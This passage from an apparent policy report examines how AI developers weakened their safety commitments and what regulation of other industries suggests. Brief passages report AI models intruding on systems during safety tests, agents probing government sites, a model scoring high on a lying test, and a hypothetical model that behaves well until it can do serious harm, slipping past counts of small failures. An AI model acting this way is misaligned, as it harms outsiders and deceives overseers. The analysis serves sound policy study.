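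| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it is safe | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless competitor, where competitive pressure is strongest. Anthropic may still choose to delay in that case, but it hasn't promised to. The promises also apply only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" of its own lead or "strong evidence" of its competitors' safety, and it expects that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in.

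In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the full *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to back this up.

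The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. How much less depends on who uses each model. Suppose OpenAI's model receives 1,000 dangerous requests and blocks 99% of them, while a competitor's model receives 100 and blocks half. Together they answer 60. If OpenAI's model blocked only 60%, it would still be more protective than the competitor's, but the two would now answer 450. Read strictly, the clause would forbid this change because the total risk would clearly rise. But OpenAI itself estimates that risk, and would do so under pressure from a competitor with lower costs.

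OpenAI disclosed the clause in its own list of changes, but the list left out a footnote. Under that footnote, smaller or adapted versions of a model that OpenAI has judged to be below the "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. According to Zhu, Google DeepMind's framework has also let the company consider risk relative to its competitors when it decides on a release. If several developers measure themselves against the least careful one, a single careless release could give all of them a reason to relax.

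### How much the promises required

It is hard to show that a developer has broken a vague commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

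Low scores are unsurprising in a young industry, and they measure what a company has written down rather than what it does. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one developer had already promised each of those things, so it is hard to argue that they were all impossible in a competitive market.

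In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies also signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which signed ten months after the others, scored lowest at 13%.

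Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters, from theft. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and eleven scored zero. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of protection by the end of 2024, and companies have good reason to keep their security private. Some signatories also built few models of their own. The White House had set up no way to check compliance, so outsiders could not tell which companies had secret protections and which had none.

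The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, several of which compete hardest at the frontier. This doesn't fit the simple view that more competition means less safety. But large companies can afford bigger safety teams, and they publish more documents where researchers can find evidence.

A more critical review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. WBUR reported the findings in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which NPR Illinois carried in July 2026.

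Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Their grades therefore reflect a demanding view of what safety requires. The finding about the pause pledges depends less on the graders, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades don't account for how developers responded to that summer's accidents.

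### Disputed releases

A few cases concern what developers did rather than how they worded their commitments. Writing for the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, Gallagher describes three releases that she considers inconsistent with the developer's own framework.

The clearest case involves xAI, which in August 2025 published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the rule didn't apply because the model was meant for programming. It later released another model that scored 49%, just within the limit. The lower score could reflect a real improvement, or the company could have worked on the score until the model passed.

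Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how its safety framework is read. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics said the framework required a model with that rating to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Google relied on existing safety tests when it updated its Deep Think mode, although the updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google later said it had also carried out further safety evaluations.

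The companies that wanted to launch Deep Think and GPT-5.3-Codex also decided what their own rules meant, and nobody else had the authority to settle the disputes before launch. Both models may still have been safe to release.

### When developers did stop

Developers have also taken on expensive safety measures. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on protections without proof that its models had crossed the threshold that required them. It treated the uncertainty as a reason to act, even though its classifiers still added substantially to the computing power its models needed.

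OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that the company had trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI suspended access, although few outsiders would have known if it hadn't. It then built new tests from the failures and improved its monitoring before restoring access for limited use.

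OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026; ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it did so because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two danger levels. The framework requires additional safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model that has reached this level or seems likely to. The pause is therefore the best available example of a developer following a costly rule it had written in advance.

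The pause also came at a bad time for OpenAI. 刘 reports that its investors were disappointed because its revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was above $11.5 billion. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that knows it is behind drops its precautions. OpenAI added precautions even though it was behind in revenue, if not necessarily in the ability of its models. The immediate harm to its business was limited, however, since Altman said that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

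*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early September, Anthropic had also revealed a temporary pause in some of its advanced training. Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions by models during its own safety tests in July. OpenAI's September pause was its second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

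Most of these pauses followed accidents that had already become public or harmed outsiders, so carrying on would also have hurt the developers. A developer facing angry victims and worried regulators has reason to spend two weeks on security even if it cares little about safety. Pausing is harder when the danger hasn't yet hurt anyone. Astra's possible "Critical" rating was partly such a case, and so was Anthropic's decision to delay its next model until January 2027, which Amodei said no incident had forced.

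### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

Anthropic's policy is meant to catch dangers early, including AI that speeds up AI research. The February 2026 version sets the threshold at a model that could compress into one year what would take two years at the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. Progress that fast could bring every other danger in the policy much sooner.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR judged that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate can't be compared directly with the policy's threshold, because it uses a later baseline and covers only one kind of task. But if progress during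 METR's baseline period was at least as fast as the 2018 to 2024 average, then on those tasks Anthropic was moving at the speed the threshold describes.

In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The error suited the company, and outside evaluators are supposed to catch errors of this kind. But readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but it means the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

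On November 10, in an amended filing for its public offering, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows either basis. The company therefore acknowledged an awkward result before it was certain, as it had in 2025 over biological weapons. It also had a legal reason to be frank, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

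Under the February text, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing much stronger security, keeping and analysing records of all its critical development work, testing its models' behaviour systematically, and letting at least one outside expert review its risk report. A delay is compulsory only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if every close competitor can show that its own models are safe. Neither condition seems to hold, because OpenAI and Google are close behind and there is no agreed way to verify their models' safety. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced later that month was voluntary, and Anthropic could end it at any time.

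This fits Karnofsky's worry about the old policy. Anthropic could admit that it had crossed the threshold partly because the admission no longer forced it to halt. A company may therefore report its models' abilities more honestly when less depends on the answer, which is a reason to let someone outside the company decide when a model has crossed a strict threshold.

### Why promises weaken

Developers often blame competition. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to commit alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI's clause is explicitly about other developers. But a company that wanted to drop its promises for other reasons could say the same. Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean internet company, also revised their frameworks mostly downwards, although neither is among the leaders in the frontier race. This is only weak evidence against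 the explanation, because together they account for just 28 of the changes to existing commitments.

Zhu has published the data, so a better test is possible. Engineers who don't know which commitments survived could estimate how much staff time, computing power and delay each one required. If competition is the main reason developers weakened commitments, they should have weakened those that were hard to keep far more often than easy ones, especially when a competitor was close behind.

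The companies may also have changed their early rules because they learned that the rules were poor. Nobody had written such frameworks before 2023, and Anthropic's trouble with its biological tests shows how a sensible-looking threshold can fail in practice. This explains why a company would replace a commitment, but not why the replacement is usually weaker. It also fits badly with the vaguer descriptions of weakened commitments, because a company that has found a better method has good reason to explain it. Researchers could test this explanation by applying an old rule and its replacement to the same models. If the new rule identifies at least as many of the dangerous ones, the change probably reflects something the company learned.

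The lack of regulation adds to competitive pressure, because a law that bound every developer would remove most of the reason to give up a costly promise. Anthropic cites the political climate as one of its reasons. But Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had spent years stalling meaningful regulation and that the race was therefore "their fault". If he is right, the companies can't treat the lack of rules as something they had no part in. The laws passed so far are only a weak test, because they mostly require developers to publish their frameworks, regardless of what the frameworks contain. The share of changes that weakened commitments was 78% before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 72% afterwards. A law that made every developer pause at the same threshold would be a stronger test. Companies that had dropped their pledges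 only because nobody else was bound should then support the law and restore their own promises.

Direct pressure from government explains less of the change at Anthropic. During its dispute with the Defense Department, the company dropped its promise to pause, which makes the timing suspicious. But the dispute was about how the military could use its models, and Anthropic refused to give way. Government pressure more plausibly explains why developers relaxed their rules on military work. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. But defence contracts also bring in revenue, so a company that wanted it would have relaxed its rules without any pressure. Comparing developers that sought such contracts with those that didn't could help separate the two motives.

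The most direct evidence would come from companies' internal records of what happened when a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. These records cover what the safety staff recommended, what the managers decided, and whether they discussed a competitor's launch date in between. An embedded evaluator could read them within days, while the company could still change its decision.

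## Whether regulation has made competing firms safer in other industries

Governments have inspected and licensed competing companies in other industries for more than a century, so researchers can check whether regulation made those companies safer while they went on competing, and which features of it mattered.

### Why a falling accident rate proves little

Hendrycks argues for regulating AI like aviation, citing a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) figure that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years. He credits the decline to the FAA itself, which must approve new aircraft designs and updates its rules as it learns from experience.

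Deaths could also have fallen because manufacturers built more reliable engines and better warning systems. Airlines and manufacturers have also worked with the FAA on voluntary safety measures since 1997, so the decline can't be due to rules alone. Its size also depends on the starting year. Two crashes killed 340 people in 1996, but hardly anyone died on a large American airline in 1998, so the huge improvement measured from 1996 almost disappears if the comparison starts in 1998.

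Researchers need to know what would have happened without regulation, and they can't find out just by comparing inspected companies with others, because inspectors tend to go where accidents happen. Suppose a factory that usually has 10 injuries a year has 16 in a bad year and then returns to 10. If the bad year brought an inspector, the inspection will seem to have prevented six injuries. But if researchers compare the factory with one that had few injuries and was never inspected, inspections will look useless. Even studies that adjust for differences between inspected and uninspected companies can be highly inaccurate, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which covers inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator.

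### Inspections chosen at random

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace regulator randomly chose some companies in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these companies with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Because the selection was random, later differences between the groups probably came from the inspections. The inspected companies had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years.

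The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt the businesses. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But the study was too small to rule out moderate costs. Its estimate of the effect on sales ranges from an 8.4% loss to an 8.8% gain.

Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that they had used insurance claims to count injuries because an inspection can change how a company keeps its own records. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled. Reported AI incidents could similarly rise after a law made developers count them properly, even if their models were becoming safer.

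Levine also warned against judging a voluntary programme by its members' safety records. One OSHA programme accepts only workplaces with injury rates below their industry's average. If 100 average companies try its methods and the methods do nothing, some will still improve by luck. Only those can join, so the programme will appear to have made its members safer.

Fines alone probably don't explain why inspections work. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the workplaces they covered in 2016. If a company has a 1% chance of being inspected each year, even a $40,000 penalty costs it only $400 a year on average. Inspectors may also point out hazards that were already costing the company money. Pointing out problems would help less with an AI developer that skipped a test because skipping it was profitable.

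### Publicity as a penalty

In 2009, OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications whenever the penalties from an inspection passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Companies with penalties just above the cutoff were much like those with penalties just below it, except that OSHA publicised their violations. Johnson (2020) used the cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* to estimate how publicity affected other workplaces.

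The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that after an OSHA press release about one workplace, others within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. Injuries also fell. By comparison, a typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. An earlier draft (Johnson, 2017) conservatively estimated at least 40, so the exact number is uncertain.

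But companies improved only where labour unions were strong. Johnson argues that this is because bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions and unions give them the power to insist. AI researchers rarely have unions, but rival developers want to hire them, which gives them some of the same power. This makes it more plausible that a careful developer can influence others through recruitment, as Amodei argues. Researchers would still need to learn about violations, though, and OSHA could publicise violations only because its inspectors had found them.

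### Airlines under price competition

Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board limited competition between American airlines by controlling their fares and routes. Congress then let the airlines compete on both but kept the FAA's safety rules. Supporters of common AI rules want a similar arrangement.

Rose (1991) found in *Fear of Flying* that airline accident rates kept falling after deregulation at about the same pace as before. Accidents per million flights were 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Among established airlines, accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71% between the 1970s and the first half of the 1980s, though they would be expected to rise if airlines were neglecting maintenance. From 1987 to 1990, rates were slightly above the trend, but Rose considered the period too short to draw conclusions.

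From 1979 to 1986, passengers were more likely to die on a flight with a new airline (about 1 in 870,000) than with an established one (1 in 11.8 million). However, the figure for new airlines is based on only three fatal accidents, so it could easily be misleading.

Financial pressure may also affect safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, its expected accident rate the following year was 7.4% lower. In the early 1980s, that would have meant a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so some airlines having better managers can't fully explain it.

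The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines and was unclear among the largest. Rose suggested that the FAA might watch large airlines more closely, or that large airlines might be able to raise money more easily. The second explanation fits Hermle and Leicht's argument that companies short of money have less freedom to put safety first.

A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, reported by BYU, complicates this. It found that airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Airlines close to their usual profits had more accidents, perhaps because a small saving could bring them up to their target. An AI developer might likewise be more tempted to cut a test short when it is close to meeting a launch date than when it is far behind.

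Airlines seldom try to attract customers by being safer than their rivals. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety*, explains this with a simple model. If *S* is the chance that a flight avoids a crash, *e*(*S*) the cost of prevention and *D* the damage a crash would do to the airline, the expected cost per flight is

*e*(*S*) + (1 − *S*)*D*

Suppose a crash would cost an airline $500 million and a new device would prevent one crash in every 10 million flights. The device saves the airline an average of $50 per flight, so the airline will buy it if it costs less than that. If each of 150 passengers would pay $1 more for the added safety, the device would be worth up to $200 per flight. But passengers can't tell which airline has the device, so they won't pay more for it, and the airline will still spend no more than $50. Regulators can require the device even if it costs more than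 that.

### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

Until the late 1990s, the owners of American nuclear reactors sold electricity at prices set mainly to cover their costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and 48 of the country's 103 reactors went to companies that sold at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at nuclear reactors in competitive markets and at other reactors. The reactors in competitive markets did at least as well on several measures, including fires and workers' exposure to radiation, and produced more electricity.

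Hausman (2014) explained in an article for the London School of Economics that a running reactor is very profitable, so its owner has good reason to avoid accidents that would shut it down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day. But the owner's incentive depends heavily on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. It would also be weaker at a plant about to close, since the owner would have little future profit to protect.

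Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of such studies. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and the effect was not statistically significant without data from 2008 and 2009. The evidence therefore gives more support to the conclusion that competition did not measurably reduce reactor safety than to the conclusion that it improved safety. Nobody could measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so Hausman had to assume that it rose and fell with the number of smaller failures.

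Checks before a plant opens may also improve safety. According to *Uranium Triangle* (2022), reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. This held after adjusting for many other differences, but the reviews were not assigned at random, so some owners who faced long reviews might have been more careful anyway.

### Self-regulation with and without sanctions

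In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. According to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, its codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for reducing pollution, so a company could in principle meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper.

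Members assessed their own progress, and nobody outside had to check. The association had never expelled a member for failing to comply, partly because antitrust law often limits how companies in an industry can punish one another. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox warned that careless companies could use membership in such a programme to look like careful ones.

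Their results supported this concern. Members reduced pollution more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The companies that joined may already have differed from the others, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, tried to separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

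The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Over the same period, membership reduced accidents by 0.66 to 2.99 a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies may gain from sharing advice on preventing accidents even when nobody can force them to follow it.

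The companies that ran American nuclear plants built a stricter system after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the institute inspected and graded plants and used pressure from other chief executives to make the worst plants improve. The title refers to the companies' fear that another accident at any one plant could ruin them all.

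The institute also had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear safety improved over the following decade, but the commission had also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to tell how much the institute contributed.

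According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later concluded that self-regulation needs both pressure from government or campaigners and impartial checks, often by third parties, to succeed. The chemical industry eventually added outside certification. The White House accord of September 2026 has outside evaluators from the start, but no fines. Hassabis's proposed standards body would be more like the nuclear institute if a government agency could act on the body's findings.

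### Railways and the automatic coupler

American railways had a safety problem in the 1880s that no company could easily solve alone. To join two freight cars, a worker often had to stand between them and guide a metal link into place by hand. In the year ending in June 1893, this work killed more than 400 people and injured about 11,000.

Inventors had already developed couplers that locked automatically. But railways constantly exchanged freight cars, and an automatic coupler worked properly only if the next car had a compatible one. A company that refitted all its own cars would still need workers to join other companies' cars by hand. The industry chose a standard design in 1887, but many railways were slow to install it.

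The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required every railway that carried goods or passengers between states to use automatic couplers and better brakes. Congress set a deadline of 1898, which regulators extended to 1900, and a $100 fine for each violation. Deaths and injuries from coupling then fell sharply, even though railways were hiring more workers. Some companies were already changing their equipment, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the law.

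Once most railways had the new couplers, the rest had a commercial reason to adopt them. This made the rule easier to enforce than a limit on AI development would be, because a developer might still gain by breaking the limit while its rivals obeyed it. Congress also knew which device to require, and nobody has an equivalent device for making AI safe.

### What drug regulation cost

A 1962 law required American drug companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before they could sell it. The number of new drugs then fell from about 42 a year to about 16. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman used earlier market trends to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole drop to it. He found little evidence that the law had kept many ineffective drugs off the market, and estimated that it harmed patients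 about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on drugs would.

Critics replied that other things had also slowed the development of new drugs. In 1978, the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules at the time. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The law therefore probably explains only part of the decline.

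A simple count also gives a useless drug the same weight as a lifesaving one. When the government had experts review about 3,400 products approved before 1962, it found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. This suggests that patients had been wasting more money than Peltzman thought. But the review couldn't show how many useful drugs companies didn't develop because of the law.

The best-known success of American drug regulation came before the 1962 law took effect. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept it off the American market by using powers from a 1938 law to ask repeatedly for better evidence of its safety. Review before sale can prevent a disaster, but further requirements may not all be worth the delay. Supporters of AI licensing would need to justify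 each test separately.

### Driverless cars

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

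California suspended Cruise without halting the whole industry. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, could still carry passengers, so customers could switch to it. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business at the end of 2024. If a regulator can tell which company is safer, it can make competition favour that company by suspending the other.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Hendrycks warns that aviation rules are "written in blood" and argues that AI rules should come before the disaster. California acted here on near misses, and its ban still let Waymo drive on city streets.

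The ban could still lead to more deaths if it moves passengers into more dangerous cars. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That overall figure may not hold on freeways. But with data from so many miles, regulators can at least compare the risk of allowing the cars with the risk of banning them.

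### What AI has and lacks

Regulation worked best in these industries under conditions that only partly exist in AI.

| Condition | Example from another industry | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents are frequent enough to measure | Workplace injuries | True of minor incidents, but not of catastrophes |
| Inspectors can recognise a fault and know how to fix it | Hand-operated couplers | Often not, because tests miss some dangers and many have no proven remedy |
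| An unsafe company loses money | A nuclear plant that has to shut down | Sometimes, if customers notice or a regulator can halt the work |
| The rules reach every important competitor | Airlines flying within the United States | Not when competitors are abroad or users can download the model |

The lack of measurable catastrophes is probably the hardest gap in the evidence to close. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and regulation cuts that to 0.5%. The chance of getting through 20 years without one rises from 82% to 90%. A catastrophe is unlikely either way, so we would learn little from 20 years without one about whether the regulation had worked.

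Regulators could instead count smaller failures, as nuclear regulators count emergency shutdowns. But the count would be useful only if the same weaknesses caused both small failures and catastrophes. For example, a model that deliberately behaved well until it could do serious harm might have few small failures to count.

Frontier AI developers would also be easier to monitor than companies in most of these industries because there are so few of them. OSHA can visit only a tiny share of American workplaces each year, but embedded evaluators could cover every frontier developer. The developers would also have a reason to watch each other, as the nuclear companies did, because an accident at one could bring stricter rules for the rest. The evaluators would still need to be independent of the companies they checked, and a lack of independence was a problem in the FAA's approval of the Boeing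 737 MAX.

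## How competition has weakened inspectors, auditors and regulators

An inspector who depends on a company has a reason to go easy on it. The company may choose, pay or employ the inspector, or be free to move to another regulator. An inspector who honestly reports problems then risks losing business, especially if the company can switch to a more lenient competitor. Competition normally improves a service for the customer, but here the customer wants a pass, and the people who need an accurate result usually aren't paying for the inspection.

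The condition for deterring a developer, *qF* ≥ *G*, also applies to inspectors. Here *G* is the business an inspector would lose by reporting honestly, *q* is the chance that someone discovers a false report, and *F* is what the inspector would then lose. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year from each client and expects to keep a satisfied one for five years. If half of all clients leave after failing an audit, each failure costs the auditor $500,000 on average. If a false pass has a 2% chance of costing the auditor a licence worth $10 million, the average loss is $200,000, so the auditor earns more by lying. A government could raise the chance of discovery above 5%, which would make the average penalty larger than the lost business. It could also stop clients from choosing their auditor, so that an honest report would no longer lose the auditor business.

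### Garages that test their customers' cars

New York State requires emissions tests for cars, and private garages do most of the testing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests done at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't undercut one another. But most of them also sell repairs, which are worth far more than the test fee, and owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a station that had failed their car.

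Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so each extra competitor turned more than 1 in 100 failures into passes. The effect was about four times as strong at stations that had opened within the past year, which had few regular customers and often closed soon afterwards.

The researchers couldn't observe cheating directly, so they looked at cases where competition should matter less. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and can't lose customers. Their pass rates didn't rise when other stations were nearby. The rules also make it harder for mechanics to hide faults by clearing the car's computer on cars from 2001 onwards. Each competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points on older cars but had almost no effect on newer ones. Competition therefore seems to weaken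 a test less when the inspector has less discretion.

The state also audited every station at least once in 2010, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109. This evidently didn't remove the incentive to be lenient.

### Credit ratings that the borrower pays for

A credit rating tells investors how likely a company is to repay its debts. Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s, when photocopying made it cheap for investors to share them, the agencies began charging the companies they rated.

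Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the credit rating business, until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. When Fitch's share of an industry was 14 percentage points higher, the older agencies' ratings were higher too, by the equivalent of raising one company in five by one step on the rating scale.

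The ratings became less informative too. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies with a speculative ("junk") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a better rating. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Companies' accounts predicted default just as well as before, so Fitch hadn't simply grown in industries where default was hard to foresee.

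Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is reputation. A strict agency loses some business now but gets it back later if investors still trust its ratings. Competition reduces those later profits, so agencies have less reason to be strict. Feedback is also slow, because many bonds don't come due for 10 or 20 years. Becker and Milbourn contrast this with stock analysts. Other studies have found that analysts' forecasts improve with competition. Investors pay analysts indirectly and soon learn whether a forecast was right. An audit for catastrophic AI risk looks more like a credit rating, since the developer would often pay for it and a mistake might not show for years.

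Other economists dispute the finding. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt, found that the older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. It also found that stronger regulation weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. The evidence from credit ratings is therefore weaker than that from New York's garages.

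### Banks that can choose their regulator

American banks can choose between a state and a national charter, and the charter determines who supervises them. If two regulators apply the same rules differently, a bank has a reason to prefer the more lenient one.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared how state and federal examiners rate the same banks. The two take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months, and rate them from 1 (sound) to 5. The law sets the rotation, so a bank in trouble can't choose the easier examiner. From 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners also tended to move ratings back toward 1 on their next turn.

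The leniency seems to have done harm. In states where the gap between examiners was wider, more banks failed, and more were unable to repay government aid after the financial crisis.

Most of the state examiners' leniency probably had causes other than competition for banks. They were more lenient when local unemployment was high, which suggests they wanted to protect jobs and lending. They were also more lenient in states that spent less of their budget on training. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks. Examiners were stricter in states where more of them later moved to financial companies. But banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to how lenient its examiners were, so leniency could still attract business, whatever its cause.

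The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that oversaw savings banks, had a more direct reason to please them because it depended on their fees. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to OTS supervision. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, say Countrywide moved because one of its previous regulators was scrutinizing property appraisals more closely and another had criticized a risky type of mortgage.

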